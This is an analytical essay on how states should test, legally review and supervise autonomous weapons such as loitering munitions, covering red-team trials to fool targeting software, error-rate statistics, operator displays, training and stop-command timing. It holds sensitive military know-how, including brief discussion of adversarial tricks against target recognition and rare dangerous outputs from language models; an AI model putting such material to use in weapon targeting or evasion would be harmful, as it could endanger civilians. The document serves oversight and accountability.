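Armies can look for these weaknesses by having a separate team try to fool the weapon. The team should know how the munition works and have one to experiment with, since an enemy may capture one. The useful results are which tricks worked, how long the team took to find them, and whether they worked repeatedly. The percentage of attempts that succeeded is less useful because it would mostly reflect how often the team chose to use each trick.

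Testers need to jam the munition's navigation and communication separately, then both at once. Jamming both shows whether the munition can still detect that it has left its area and disarm itself without help.

Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, tests must be realistic, and weapons are expected to function against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. The United States therefore already accepts realistic testing as a standard for its own weapons, whatever wording states choose in Geneva.

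### Software that gets the right answer for the wrong reason

Machine learning makes it harder to know which test conditions are similar. A person would consider a tractor on dry ground and the same tractor in mud almost the same test, but a network that learned to associate mud with military vehicles may score them very differently. Testers can check for this by changing only the background. If the match score rises sharply with mud, they have found a weakness that an average score over thousands of pictures might hide.

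Rare objects cause a similar problem. A test image set may contain hundreds of ordinary cars and no horse-drawn carts, because the people who compiled it live in a country without them. The network will still respond if a cart appears, and may do so with high confidence. Testers should include objects that the developers did not use in training, and keep those images from the developers until the test.

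Language models need additional tests. Staff might use one to summarise reports about a target area, and it could omit a school or give a different answer when someone rephrases the question. Many models also choose their words partly at random. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a request in 2 per cent of runs, ten repetitions have only an 18 per cent chance of revealing it. Testers need to vary the wording, repeat each request many times, and check the model's explanation against the original reports instead of accepting it as evidence.

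Ukraine's delegate considered legal reviews especially important for technologies whose capabilities people do not fully understand. But if the engineers don't know why the network identified a cart as a launcher, the lawyers reviewing the weapon can only restrict its use or refuse to approve it.

### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that are party to it to review any new weapon they study, develop, acquire or adopt, to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The duty therefore also applies to a state that buys a finished munition abroad. The buyer can use the seller's tests but has to make its own legal assessment, because the two states may have joined different treaties and may plan to use the weapon differently.

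The reviewer asks whether a treaty specifically prohibits the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether it is indiscriminate by nature. For an autonomous weapon, the reviewer also needs to know whether users can limit its effects as the law requires. The phrase "some or all circumstances" allows the reviewer to approve a weapon for some uses but not others. The brigade's munition might be lawful over a closed airfield in daylight but not over a busy road at night. The approval should then list the restrictions on its use, and commanders still have to judge whether each attack is lawful.

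Article 36 does not prescribe a procedure or oblige states to publish their findings. States in the GGE disagreed about how firmly a new text should require reviews. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes how, at the chair's online consultation in January 2026, a few participants complained that the draft recommended reviews, testing and training when these should be obligations. Stop Killer Robots wanted to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations", so that the whole list could become the basis for legal rules.

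By September the draft used "must" but tied the duty to each state's obligations under international law. Peru wanted to remove "as appropriate", which it feared some might read as a retreat from existing duties. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair rewrote the paragraph again on 3 September to accommodate states with different obligations. Turkey, for example, is not a party to the protocol.

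Membership of the protocol does not reliably show whether a state reviews its weapons. Ukraine's delegate, who regarded reviews as an emerging standard of international law, pointed out that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures and some parties to it have none. A buyer should therefore ask to see a state's procedure.

The United Kingdom saw the most value in the clause that encourages states to exchange their practices voluntarily. Since 2023, Australia has organised meetings where government experts exchange practices for autonomous weapons. Such exchanges can help a state with few specialists build its own procedure. They are unlikely to include the test results of a particular weapon, because the December draft made allowances for national security and commercial secrets.

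### Which changes require another review

A legal review applies to the weapon as it was when the lawyers examined it. Under the December draft, states would be asked to review modifications with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Stop Killer Robots wanted to delete "significant" because the word allowed permissive interpretations. By September the draft used "substantial", which worried Belgium, Mexico and others. Mozambique and the United Kingdom preferred "material", which the British delegate called the more familiar standard in legal reviews. The chair adopted "material" throughout the text on 3 September and said "substantially" was unhelpfully ambiguous.

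"Substantial" suggests a large change, whereas lawyers usually call a fact material if it could affect a decision. When a crew lowers the munition's threshold, it changes a single number, but the change is clearly material because in the earlier illustration it made mistakes with civilian vehicles ten times as likely. A complete rewrite of the battery software may be a large change but not affect what the munition attacks.

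However, engineers often cannot tell whether a change is material until they have tested it. Suppose the old and new versions of a network each make five mistakes in 1,000 encounters. The old version mistakes five tractors for launchers, while the new one mistakes five ambulances for launchers. This is a worse legal problem because ambulances have special protection, but engineers would notice the change only by comparing the mistakes one by one.

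For this reason, the decision to retest should not depend on whether anyone expects a change to have a material effect. The American directive follows this approach by requiring that the system be tested again after any change made since operational testing, to make sure that the change has not degraded critical safety features. Lawyers can then use the results to decide whether the system also needs a new legal review.

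Small changes can also add up. If each of twenty updates increases the error rate by 5 per cent of its previous value, each may look immaterial, but together they raise the rate to about 2.7 times the original. Engineers should therefore compare each version with the one the lawyers approved, not only with the version before it.

Some delegations wanted to delete the clause on modifications or merge it with the one on new weapons. Spain, Peru and Ukraine defended it as a safeguard. They were right, because a state could otherwise review the munition once and treat every later network as part of the same weapon. But the clause does not cover moving an unmodified weapon to new surroundings. If an army sends the munition from a desert to a forest, the old test results may no longer apply.

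Armies have a good reason to resist long reviews, because an inventive enemy can make software outdated within weeks if it isn't updated. Participants in the January consultation noted that developers update AI systems continuously, and some wanted the text to require new training and technical support after modifications. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* uses cyber weapons, which also evolve, as a guide to when a learning system should trigger a review.

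As a workable compromise, lawyers could approve a range of changes in advance. They could let engineers retrain the network on new pictures of the same vehicles, provided the sensors stay the same, no new type of target is added and the error rate stays below an agreed limit. The lawyers would review any change outside that range.

Engineers can test each new version on stored recordings within hours. But if they use the same recordings every time, they may gradually fit the network to those recordings instead of improving it. They also need new recordings, especially from the places where the army uses the weapon.

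### Records and incident investigation

The army will learn in combat whether the trials were representative. Suppose the munition passed 2,995 trials, then makes three mistakes in its first 500 encounters with civilian vehicles. If its true error rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of three or more mistakes in 500 encounters would be only about 1.4 per cent. The army should suspect that combat conditions differ from those in the trials and suspend the approval until it knows why.

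An army can calculate the weapon's error rate only if it records encounters. Without those records, it may notice a problem only after reports of civilian deaths.

The December draft required states to have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve IHL violations. On 3 September the chair reduced the clause to what he considered its essence, without interfering in states' internal affairs. Utrecht University's proposal to require operational logs would have made the clause much more useful, because investigators can do little without data.

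A useful log contains the software version, target profile, map, time limit and the name of the person who activated the weapon. It also records the munition's position, the images before the strike, the match score and any commands the munition received. A munition that destroys itself on impact destroys any log it carries, so the crew can save the settings before launch, and the munition can transmit its position and match score during the search. If jamming blocks the transmission, a recorder that survives the explosion may be the only source of data from the search, but it adds weight and cost.

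Near misses deserve the same attention as strikes. If an operator stops a weapon diving towards an ambulance, there may have been no violation, and the December clause would not clearly require an investigation. But the recording would reveal the same fault as a strike, and investigating it would let engineers correct the fault before anyone dies.

Investigators may also need to examine the actions of people outside the brigade. On 2 September, a legal adviser speaking for the organisation IHLYI urged states to consider the responsibility of people who design, program or test these weapons at private companies. Test records should therefore show who approved an exception or accepted a known fault.

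### The evidence a reviewer should demand

A reviewer has the most influence before the state signs the purchase contract. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a SIPRI report by Goussac and Boulanin (2026), recommends that states adapt their purchasing processes to their commitments on responsible military AI and publish clear expectations for suppliers. States are also changing these processes to buy AI faster. This makes it more important to set requirements early, because a supplier that has not promised to provide its test data may later withhold it or charge for it.

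For the brigade's munition, the contract should give the reviewer access to:

- the statement of intended use, and the error rates that the army decided to accept before testing
- a record of every trial, including failed and abandoned tests
- separate results for each important condition, with the number of independent encounters
- a comparison between the simulator and field trials
- a list of the tricks that fooled the weapon, and what the manufacturer did about them
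- trials of the area limit, the time limit, the stop command and the response to a lost link
- the exact software version tested, and notice of every later change
- a sample log from which someone outside the company has reconstructed why the munition attacked

If part of this is missing, the reviewer can still approve a narrower use. For example, three thousand independent encounters without a mistake on open farmland in summer could support approval for similar farmland in summer, but not for a village in the snow. The approval should state this limit in terms that the brigade's staff can apply when they draw the search area.

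## What commanders and operators need to be told

A limit in the approval protects people only if those who use the munition know about it. The brigade's staff did not attend the trials, and officers planning an attack overnight will not read several thousand test records. Someone has to summarize the few facts in those records that matter for the attack. The staff also need facts that no manufacturer can supply, such as who has been driving through the valley this week.

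Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement to the GGE in March, describes "functional understanding" as a key component of meaningful human control. Commanders and operators do not have to understand the code to have it. For the munition, it means that an officer can say beforehand which objects in the valley would set off a strike and which conditions make mistakes more likely.

### Knowing the weapon and knowing the valley

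In an example with invented numbers, the munition's manual gives an error rate of 1 in 1,000 for ordinary civilian vehicles. According to an annex, the software mistakes 3 in 10 timber lorries for launchers, because a raised loading crane has a similar outline. The search area contains 50 civilian vehicles, including four timber lorries that serve a sawmill.

One officer has read the whole manual but believes that only farmers use the valley. She expects 50 ordinary vehicles and calculates a 5 per cent chance of at least one mistake. Her colleague has an excellent list of the traffic, including the timber lorries, but knows only the headline figure of 1 in 1,000. He also arrives at 5 per cent. With both pieces of information, and treating the errors as independent, they would have calculated

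P = 1 − 0.999^46 × 0.7^4 = 0.77

The real risk is therefore 77 per cent. Neither officer made an arithmetic mistake, and more detail of the kind each already had would not have helped. Once somebody compares the annex with the traffic list, the staff can easily cut the risk to about 4.5 per cent by excluding the sawmill road or waiting until Sunday, when the lorries are parked in a shed.

In most armies, testers know how the weapon fails, while intelligence staff know the area where it will be used. The manual should therefore describe failures in terms that intelligence staff can look for. "Lorries with raised cranes" and "wet roads at dusk" are useful entries, but "objects with low texture contrast" will probably mean nothing to the person counting vehicles.

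### What each person needs, and when

| Stage | Person | Information | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before activation | Commander | Tested limits, expected mistakes in this area, civilians and protected objects there, date of that information | Whether to use this weapon here |
| Before activation | Planning staff | What the target profile matches, known failure conditions, any fallback rules | Area, duration and types of target |
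| Before activation | Operator | The settings actually loaded, and when she must stop the attack or ask for orders | Whether to activate |
| During operation | Operator | Position, mode, current match and its score, link state, time left to stop it | Continue, restrict or stop |
| During operation | Commander | New reports of civilians, lost links, departures from the plan | Whether to end the whole attack |
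| Afterwards | Commander and operator | What the munition struck, and which match led to the strike | Whether to launch the next one |
| Afterwards | Engineers and investigators | The full log, with images and software version | What to repair, restrict or report |

Before activation, staff need to know what a target profile covers, and its name is a poor guide. "Air-defence vehicle" describes what they want to hit, but the software responds to an outline and a heat pattern. They would learn more from pictures, provided these include the civilian objects that the munition wrongly matched in trials. Staff should also see how much testing supports each stated limit. If the testers flew only nine encounters in snow, the number nine should appear next to "snow", because a tick alone would suggest that the munition had been tested enough in snow.

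Each entry about the valley needs a date and a source, since a count of civilians from this morning's drone flight deserves more weight than one from last month's map. An entry of "no civilians observed" also needs careful reading, because it may mean that someone searched the area thoroughly or that cloud hid it.

*During operation*, a supervisor must have awareness of the situation, enough time, and a mechanism for intervening, such as a communication link or physical controls, according to the ICRC's 2019 working paper. A display can report on all of these, but a careless design can make each of them look better than it is. A green light for the radio link may mean only that the operator's own transmitter works, so a message such as "Last reply 9 seconds ago" is less misleading. A dot on a map hides the possibility that jamming has put the munition's position estimate out by kilometres,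 so the display should draw a circle of possible positions and show how the munition is navigating.

The display also has to show unmistakably whether the munition needs the operator's approval to attack or will attack unless she objects. If she mistakes the second mode for the first, she will think that waiting is safe. The countdown should end at the last moment when a stop command can still take effect, because a countdown to impact would still show time remaining when it was too late to stop the attack.

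After an attack, the brigade needs a quick explanation before the next launch and a thorough one later. The quick explanation is the last image, the match score and the rule that led to the dive. If the image shows a timber lorry, the commander can suspend further launches without waiting for an engineer to explain the network.

### Showing what the system is doing, why, and what it expects

Researchers who study how people work with machines call a system transparent if its users can see enough of its workings to understand and predict it. Many of them use the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which J. Y. Chen and colleagues published at the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. It has three levels, and experimenters usually add them one on top of another:

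- Level 1 covers what the system is doing and what it intends. The munition is searching the northern half of the valley for launchers.
- Level 2 adds the reasoning. It selected this vehicle because the outline and a radar signal match, and ignored the next one because it emits no signal.
- Level 3 adds what the system expects to happen. It will strike in 40 seconds, and the vehicle may drive behind a barn before then.

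All of this information comes from the system itself. If the software fails to detect a bus beside the launcher, none of the three levels will include the bus. The operator needs something to check the software's output against, such as the unprocessed video or a report from another drone.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested the model with 131 students in Australia. Each student completed 200 missions, choosing one of two uncrewed vehicles for each. They had to weigh travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could discover the vehicle, and allow for obstacles such as rain. A decision aid recommended one of the vehicles but was wrong in a quarter of the missions. The students had 25 seconds to accept or reject each recommendation.

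In half the missions, the students saw only how the aid ranked the importance of the three criteria. In the other half, a fuller display also showed the factors the aid had considered and the scores it had calculated. A student could find an error by comparing this display with the map. For example, if it was raining on a vehicle's route but the graph had no rain symbol, the aid had overlooked the rain.

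| Measure | Basic display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload, rated from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

The fuller display made people faster, lightened their work and led them to accept more good advice, but it hardly changed how often they caught bad advice. In 100 missions with 25 wrong recommendations, they followed about seven of those 25 with either display. Catching bad advice matters most to the people in the valley, because a supervisor must reject wrong matches to protect civilians.

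A summary score such as d′ (d-prime), which psychologists often report, can conceal this. It is zero if people accept correct and incorrect advice equally often, and it rises as they distinguish the two better. In this experiment it rose from 1.81 to 2.15, almost entirely because people accepted correct advice more often. An army that buys an interface should ask for the two acceptance rates separately.

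*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six experiments with similar tasks and found the same pattern: more correct acceptances, quicker decisions and less workload, but no reliable gain in correct rejections and a stronger tendency to agree with the aid.

Two of those experiments, with 73 and 88 students, also let participants choose when to open the fuller display. They opened it in only 39 and 43 per cent of missions, although they did not have to wait for it. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 never opened it, and having the choice did not make decisions more accurate. Designers should therefore keep vital information, such as the image of the target and the time left to stop, permanently on the screen.

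The recommendation may be part of the problem. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 142 students saw similar information with and without a recommended choice. Recommendations made their decisions faster and more accurate, but also made them worse at noticing whether the system's information was correct. The extra information significantly improved their choices only when a recommendation came with it, so removing recommendations would be a poor solution. A designer could show the operator the image for a moment before adding the software's recommendation. The experiment did not test that sequence, and in a fast attack there may be no time for it.

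Some studies found greater benefits. *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016) reports an experiment in which an agent recommended plans for several uncrewed vehicles and was wrong in three missions out of eight. According to the abstract, performance and trust rose with each level of transparency, while workload and response time did not. The form of the display may partly explain such differences. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* attributes its participants' faster decisions and lower workload to icons and graphs, since earlier studies had mostly used text.

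The broadest comparison, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir's *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022), reviewed 17 experiments. Overall, the results favoured transparency, and only two experiments found that it increased workload. But twelve of the 17 used people without professional experience of the task, mostly students and local volunteers.

Experiments with licensed nuclear plant operators had more mixed results. The operators reported better awareness when spoken and visual messages told them which equipment had failed and why, but not when the system reported only what had failed. This supports adding reasons to a display. In another experiment, however, operators detected fewer irregularities in the plant itself when separate screens showed everything an automated agent was doing there. They may have been watching the agent instead of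 the reactor. Similarly, a weapon operator studying the munition's match scores could fail to notice the bus.

### Confidence scores

The students in the 2024 experiment worked with or without a label that described the aid as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers told them that these labels meant 90 and 60 per cent, and the aid was in fact right in 45 of 50 "highly confident" cases and 30 of 50 others. Yet Tatasciore and colleagues found no overall benefit. The labels changed how cautious students were but did not make them better at telling right advice from wrong. When the label showed high confidence, students accepted more correct advice (91 per cent, compared with 87) but rejected less wrong advice (64 per cent, compared with 74).

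A label of this kind is least helpful when the software gives a wrong match a high score. It may still help an operator with many matches decide which to examine first, but she should look at the image even when the score is high.

Other results are mixed. Participants in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) trusted the better of two systems more when they saw percentages for both, so people can use numbers to compare systems. But that study measured trust, and a person who trusts the better system can still accept its occasional mistakes. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people felt surer of their own decisions when the AI displayed high certainty. Their confidence averaged between 5.6 and 5.8 on a seven-point scale when the AI's advice was wrong, almost as high as when it was right.

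All of this assumes that the score is accurate. A score is calibrated if nine out of ten matches marked "90 per cent" are correct, and so on for the other values. Calibration can disappear when the munition moves to a new place, even if its sensor works exactly as before. If T is the number of real targets, C the number of civilian vehicles, d the share of targets that the software recognises and f the share of civilian vehicles that it mistakes for targets, then

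share of matches that are correct = dT / (dT + fC)

The looser threshold in the earlier example finds 95 of 100 launchers and mistakes 1 in 100 civilian vehicles for launchers. On a test range with equal numbers of both, 99 per cent of matches are correct. In an area with 4 launchers and 800 civilian vehicles, the software will on average find 3.8 launchers and produce 8 false matches, so only 32 per cent of matches are correct. A display that used the test-range figure there would show a 99 per cent chance that each match is correct, when about two-thirds are wrong.

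Engineers can correct the score for the expected traffic, but only if the staff have counted that traffic, and the corrected score is no more accurate than their count. The commander may find a sentence such as "In this area, expect about two false matches for every correct one" more useful than a score. She might then decide against using a mode in which the munition attacks unless someone objects.

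### Explanations that persuade

Explanations have a similar weakness, because they can make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a test in which people first answered on their own, then saw an AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation of it. Seeing the AI's answer improved their accuracy to 49.8 per cent. After they saw the explanation, their accuracy was 48.8 per cent, but their average confidence had risen from 3.61 to 3.81.

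Professional experience may not prevent this. In a study of medical diagnosis, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), participants rated their trust in their own manual scoring at 8.4 on average, in an AI without explanations at 7.3, and in an AI with explanations at 8.8. One called the explanations "the confirmation for me". The researchers concluded that this trust was misplaced.

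Eye tracking suggests how explanations can cause harm. When nurse schedulers in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) received explanations of an AI's advice, their attention shifted to the explanations from the shift plan they were supposed to check. Three participants overlooked the explanations altogether. The explanations changed neither how much advice people accepted nor how confident they felt, so the harm here is less certain than in the medical study. Still, an operator cannot watch a vehicle while she is reading why the software chose it.

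These were civilian tasks without an enemy or a moving target, so the figures cannot be assumed to apply to the valley. Direct military evidence remains scarce. The studies do justify testing an explanation before relying on it. Engineers can do that by altering the image, as testers do to check whether a system relies on mud. If the display gives a raised launcher as the reason for a match, but removing the launcher from the image barely changes the score, the explanation is false, however sensible it sounds.

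### Secrecy and overload

Armies have a good reason to restrict access to the list of tricks that fool the munition. An enemy who obtained it would know how to hide launchers, or how to draw a strike onto a civilian lorry and film the result. But an operator who never sees the list will approve a match that any tester would have recognised as suspect.

One compromise is to tell crews when the software is unreliable but not why. For instance, they could be told not to rely on a match near burning buildings, without being told which part of the heat pattern causes the error. This fails if the instruction is so vague that crews ignore it, and the commander who approves the attack should see the full list of failure conditions in any case. Commercial secrecy is easier to handle because operators don't need source code or training data, which Turkey says states need not share. They do need the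 failure conditions, and a buyer can demand those in the contract.

Too much information can be as harmful as too little. If an operator supervises sixteen munitions and each reports its position, mode, match, score, link state and remaining time, she faces 96 changing readings. *Teammates Instead of Tools* cites a simulation in which one operator controlled only four vehicles on reconnaissance missions. Although the operator had no enemy to deal with, the workload exceeded the acceptable limit for most of the mission, and performance suffered.

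A designer can reduce the operator's load by showing one munition in detail when it finds a match and keeping the others as small symbols. But the software then selects what the operator sees in detail, and a munition that wrongly finds nothing to report will remain a small symbol. The number of munitions per operator is also a design decision. If an operator cannot examine two matches at once, the munitions should not be able to start two dives at once without her approval.

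### What training has to add

Operators need practice with a display before they have to use it in an attack. In the second of their 2025 experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues found no benefit from the fuller display during the first block of 50 missions. By the third block, participants who had it decided faster and more accurately than those with the basic one. The participants were students who had watched a long presentation and practised the task by hand before they started, so a short briefing on a new display will probably achieve little.

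Explaining a system to operators in advance may help more than showing confidence estimates next to its advice. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had students steer a simulated ship to avoid collisions, using an aid that was right in 87.5 per cent of the cases requiring a turn. In an earlier study, students had followed a similar aid only 71 per cent of the time. When the researchers explained beforehand which factors the aid considered, students followed its advice more appropriately and kept their ships further apart. Confidence estimates brought no such gain. However, the researchers had also changed the aid to take the rules of navigation into account, which may partly explain the better results.

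The students in the Australian experiments learned after every mission whether the advice had been right, but the munition's crew may wait days for a damage assessment or never receive one. Training therefore has to provide this feedback, for example by using recorded flights for which engineers have established what each object was.

Instructors also need to add mistakes to the training, because at a rate of one mistake per 1,000 civilian vehicles, a trainee could watch hundreds of encounters without seeing one. She should see many mistakes, including some with high match scores, and instructors should tell her that mistakes are rarer in use. They must mark her separately on correct and wrong matches. Otherwise, if 95 per cent of the recorded matches are correct, a trainee who approves everything will get a mark of 95 per cent.

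Military education may improve people's judgement of such systems. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 West Point cadets a target identification task, followed by advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets adjusted their trust in the algorithm better than members of the public of similar age and education, but the researchers could not prove that training was the reason. Fewer than half of the cadets they contacted completed the survey, which took about twelve minutes and involved no physical danger.

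Commanders need instruction too. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, asks states to train the people who approve the use of military AI as well as those who operate it. A sensible exam for the brigade's officers would describe ten valleys and have them identify those where the munition would exceed its tested limits. It should include some valleys where the correct answer is not to use the munition.

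After a software update, crews must relearn part of what they know about the system. An operator who has learned to distrust it when it identifies timber lorries as targets will keep doing so after engineers have fixed that fault. If nobody tells her that the new version mistakes ambulances for targets instead, she may not look closely at them.

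## Calculating whether a human can stop an attack in time

A well-trained operator may recognise a false match at once and still be too late to stop the weapon's dive. The GGE's December 2025 draft asked for weapons that people can deactivate "in a timely manner", but gave no way to tell whether a weapon qualifies. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) more specifically requires the system to allow the operator enough time to comprehend the incoming information and make decisions. Engineers can check this by comparing the time the operator needs with the time the system allows.

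time available = last moment at which anyone can stop the attack − first usable warning

time needed = noticing + understanding + deciding + sending the command + the weapon's response

A person can stop the attack only if the time available exceeds the time needed. The difference is the margin.

A warning is usable once the operator's screen shows enough that a trained person could tell the attack may have to stop. Testers can find that moment by showing a recording to other trained operators and noting when most of them recognise the problem. If video of a bus reaches the screen two seconds after the munition's camera captures it, timing starts when the bus appears on the screen.

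The last moment is the time by which the munition must have turned away or disarmed its warhead to spare the people at the target. If testers instead use the last moment at which a command can arrive, they have already subtracted the weapon's response time, and subtracting it again would count it twice.

| Step | What it covers | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | From the usable warning to the operator's first reaction | Eye tracking, or a key she presses when something looks wrong, in drills that give her no hint of when to expect a problem |
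| Understanding | Until she knows what has changed and which munition it affects | Interrupt some drills and ask her |
| Deciding | Until she presses the stop control, including any call for permission | The time recorded for the keypress |
| Sending | Until the munition receives the command | Synchronised clocks at both ends, with repeated attempts over a poor link |
| Response | Until the munition has turned away or disarmed its warhead | Flights with a dummy warhead at different speeds and dive angles |

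Operators often understand a warning and decide what to do at the same time, and interrupting a drill to time them separately disturbs both. The total time from the warning until the munition is safe is therefore the more reliable figure, but timings for the separate steps help designers see where they could save time.

In an illustrative case, a bus turns onto the track beside the target vehicle. The operator needs 10 seconds to notice the bus, 15 to understand that it will stop there and 10 to decide. The command takes 2 seconds to arrive and the munition takes 3 to turn away, for a total of 40 seconds. If the warning comes 60 seconds before the last moment, she has 20 seconds to spare. If it comes 30 seconds before, she is still deciding when time runs out and cannot stop the attack, even if every part of the stop control works.

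She takes 35 of the 40 seconds, so a radio that delivered commands instantly would only reduce the total to 38. Clear orders could save more time. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) calls for guidelines on when a human can override an engagement. If the brigade has ordered her to stop the attack whenever a civilian vehicle comes within 200 metres of the target, she might decide in 2 seconds instead of 10. If it requires her to telephone the commander first, the call alone could take a minute.

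A weapon that fails this test is not necessarily unlawful. McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, points out that IHL does not require any particular degree of intervention, and that people often tolerate being unable to intervene, as with mines and some missiles in flight. He infers a simpler requirement, that the people responsible must be able to intervene enough to meet their legal obligations. If the margin is negative, the brigade cannot rely on the operator's intervention to meet those obligations.

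The same calculation can show that a weapon labelled as supervised is effectively unsupervised. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adapted a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, in which a human supervises the weapon at level four and nobody does at level five. A munition with a stop button and a 30-second warning appears to be at level four, but an operator who needs 40 seconds to respond has no more influence over the strike than at level five.

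### Why the average is the wrong figure

Suppose the brigade runs 100 drills. In 90 of them the operator and the munition together take 34 seconds, and in the other 10, when someone is talking to her on the radio, they take 94. The average is 40 seconds, but with a 60-second warning the munition would still have struck beside the bus in 10 of the 100 drills.

The 95th percentile is the time within which 95 per cent of the drills finish. Here it is 94 seconds, which shows a designer that 60 seconds is not enough. Even if the design allows 94 seconds, one stop in twenty may come too late, so an army may want a higher percentile for attacks near a village. It should choose the percentile before the drills, for the same reason that testers fix the number of permitted failures in advance.

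The warning time varies too, because a bus may come into view far down the road or from behind a barn. Testers should therefore calculate the margin separately for each drill and count how often it is positive. By the formula for reliability trials, 59 independent drills without a late stop would support a success rate of 95 per cent.

Testers have to count a drill as a failure if the operator never pressed the button. If they leave such drills out because there is no reaction time to record, an operator who reacts quickly in half the drills and not at all in the rest will appear excellent.

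Adding up the slow cases of the individual steps can also mislead. In a hypothetical system, noticing, understanding and deciding take an average of 10, 15 and 10 seconds, and the technical steps always take 5. The human times follow bell curves with standard deviations of 4, 6 and 4 seconds. If they vary independently, the 95th percentile of the total is about 54 seconds. If they rise and fall together, as when a tired operator is slow at all three steps, it is about 63. A 60-second warning is therefore long enough only in the first case, although the figures for each step are the same in both. Timing whole drills avoids this problem.

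Drills should use the crews who will operate the weapon. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) measured when people intervened relative to a robot's predefined failure point. Novices intervened earlier and at more uniform times, whereas experienced users gave the robot longer to resolve the problem. Waiting may have been sensible with these civilian robots, but an experienced operator who waits to see whether a munition corrects itself has less time left to stop the attack.

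### Defence against missiles

Close-in defences leave the least time. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by ARI, an American group that campaigns on AI policy, lists the Phalanx gun and the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems among weapons that can engage targets without a human pulling the trigger for each shot. A separate ARI article says that Aegis and Patriot leave supervisors a window in the "low single-digit seconds". This is ARI's summary, not an official measurement, but the order of magnitude is plausible for the last stage of an attack, since a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its final 1.5 kilometres in five seconds.

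A crew already watching a particular object on radar would be much faster than the brigade's operator. But if the crew took one second to notice a problem, two to understand it and one to decide, and the equipment took another second to respond, stopping the attack would take five seconds, which is too long for a three-second window.

Time pressure also makes decisions worse. According to *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, published by ICRAC, an academic campaign group on military robots, it leads operators to suppress doubt, neglect ambiguity and favour evidence that confirms what they believe. ICRAC's example is the Patriot system that shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in Iraq in 2003 (misdated to 2004 in the guidelines), killing three people. The deaths alone do not show that more time would have prevented them, but they are a reminder that a crew can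 act within the time available and still make the wrong choice.

One response would be to guarantee supervisors at least five seconds to intervene. ARI considers the objection that this would put American forces at a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded systems that engage at machine speed. It replies that American systems already work with delays, such as slow data links, and account for them in how they engage.

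The reply shows that some delay is tolerable, but a delay that armed forces cannot avoid is a poor reason to add another. Five seconds would also achieve little unless the supervisor was already watching the right object. If she needed 40 seconds, the rule would slow the ship's defences without giving her enough time to use her veto.

The crew can intervene much more effectively before the missile appears. If a friendly helicopter is due in 20 minutes, the commander has ample time to take the defences out of automatic mode or bar them from firing into one sector. The same formula applies to this earlier decision, but the margin is measured in minutes.

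### A loitering munition that an operator can wave off

A loitering munition can wait before striking, which gives its designer more freedom. *Loitering Munitions* (Center for the Study of the Drone, 2017) describes this ability as a defining characteristic because it gives the person choosing the target time to decide what to strike and when.

Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, catalogued 24 loitering munitions, which at least 16 states had acquired. They found that manufacturers advertise most existing models as requiring an operator to approve each strike. As advertised, the operator also monitors the munition over a two-way link and can abort, or "wave off", a strike if conditions change. Bode and Watts stress, however, that public sources contain little information about how good this control is in practice.

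Field tests show that the abort mechanism can work. The War Zone, an American defence news site, reports a test in which a Hero 400EC locked onto floating hulks and metal containers, began its final attack and broke off before impact. The crew repeated this several times from a helicopter. But they knew beforehand that they would abort each attack, so they did not have to notice or understand anything unexpected, or decide what to do. In the illustrative case, such a test would measure only the last 5 of the 40 seconds.

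The War Zone's *Secretive Army Suicide Drone Smashed Mock Air Defenses During Advanced War Games* describes a control system that shows the operator the drone's video until impact. She can steer the drone away if bystanders suddenly appear, but whether she can do so in time depends on how long before impact they appear.

Suppose the brigade's munition dives for 15 seconds and, to abort, must turn away at least 2 seconds before impact. If it announces its chosen target only when the dive begins, the operator has 13 seconds to stop it. To give her the 40 seconds she needs on average, it would have to circle for another 27 seconds after the announcement. For the slow case of 94 seconds, it would have to circle for 81. The delay that makes her veto usable also gives the target time to drive away or shoot the munition down.

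Circling does not help people who arrive later. If the operator needs 40 seconds, she cannot save passengers on a bus that first becomes visible less than 42 seconds before impact. In the slow case, the figure is 96 seconds. At 50 kilometres an hour, a bus covers about 600 metres in 42 seconds and 1.3 kilometres in 96. The display therefore has to show the roads for more than a kilometre around the target. If trees hide them, the staff have to assume a bus could come.

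A manufacturer's brochure is a poor basis for any of these figures. According to the ICRC (2023), a UN panel's report appeared to describe the Turkish Kargu-2 munition as a lethal autonomous weapon that forces in Libya had used without human supervision. The manufacturer replied that an operator fully performs the weapon's missions, although it had earlier advertised the weapon in very different terms. Buyers should instead ask for recordings of timed aborts.

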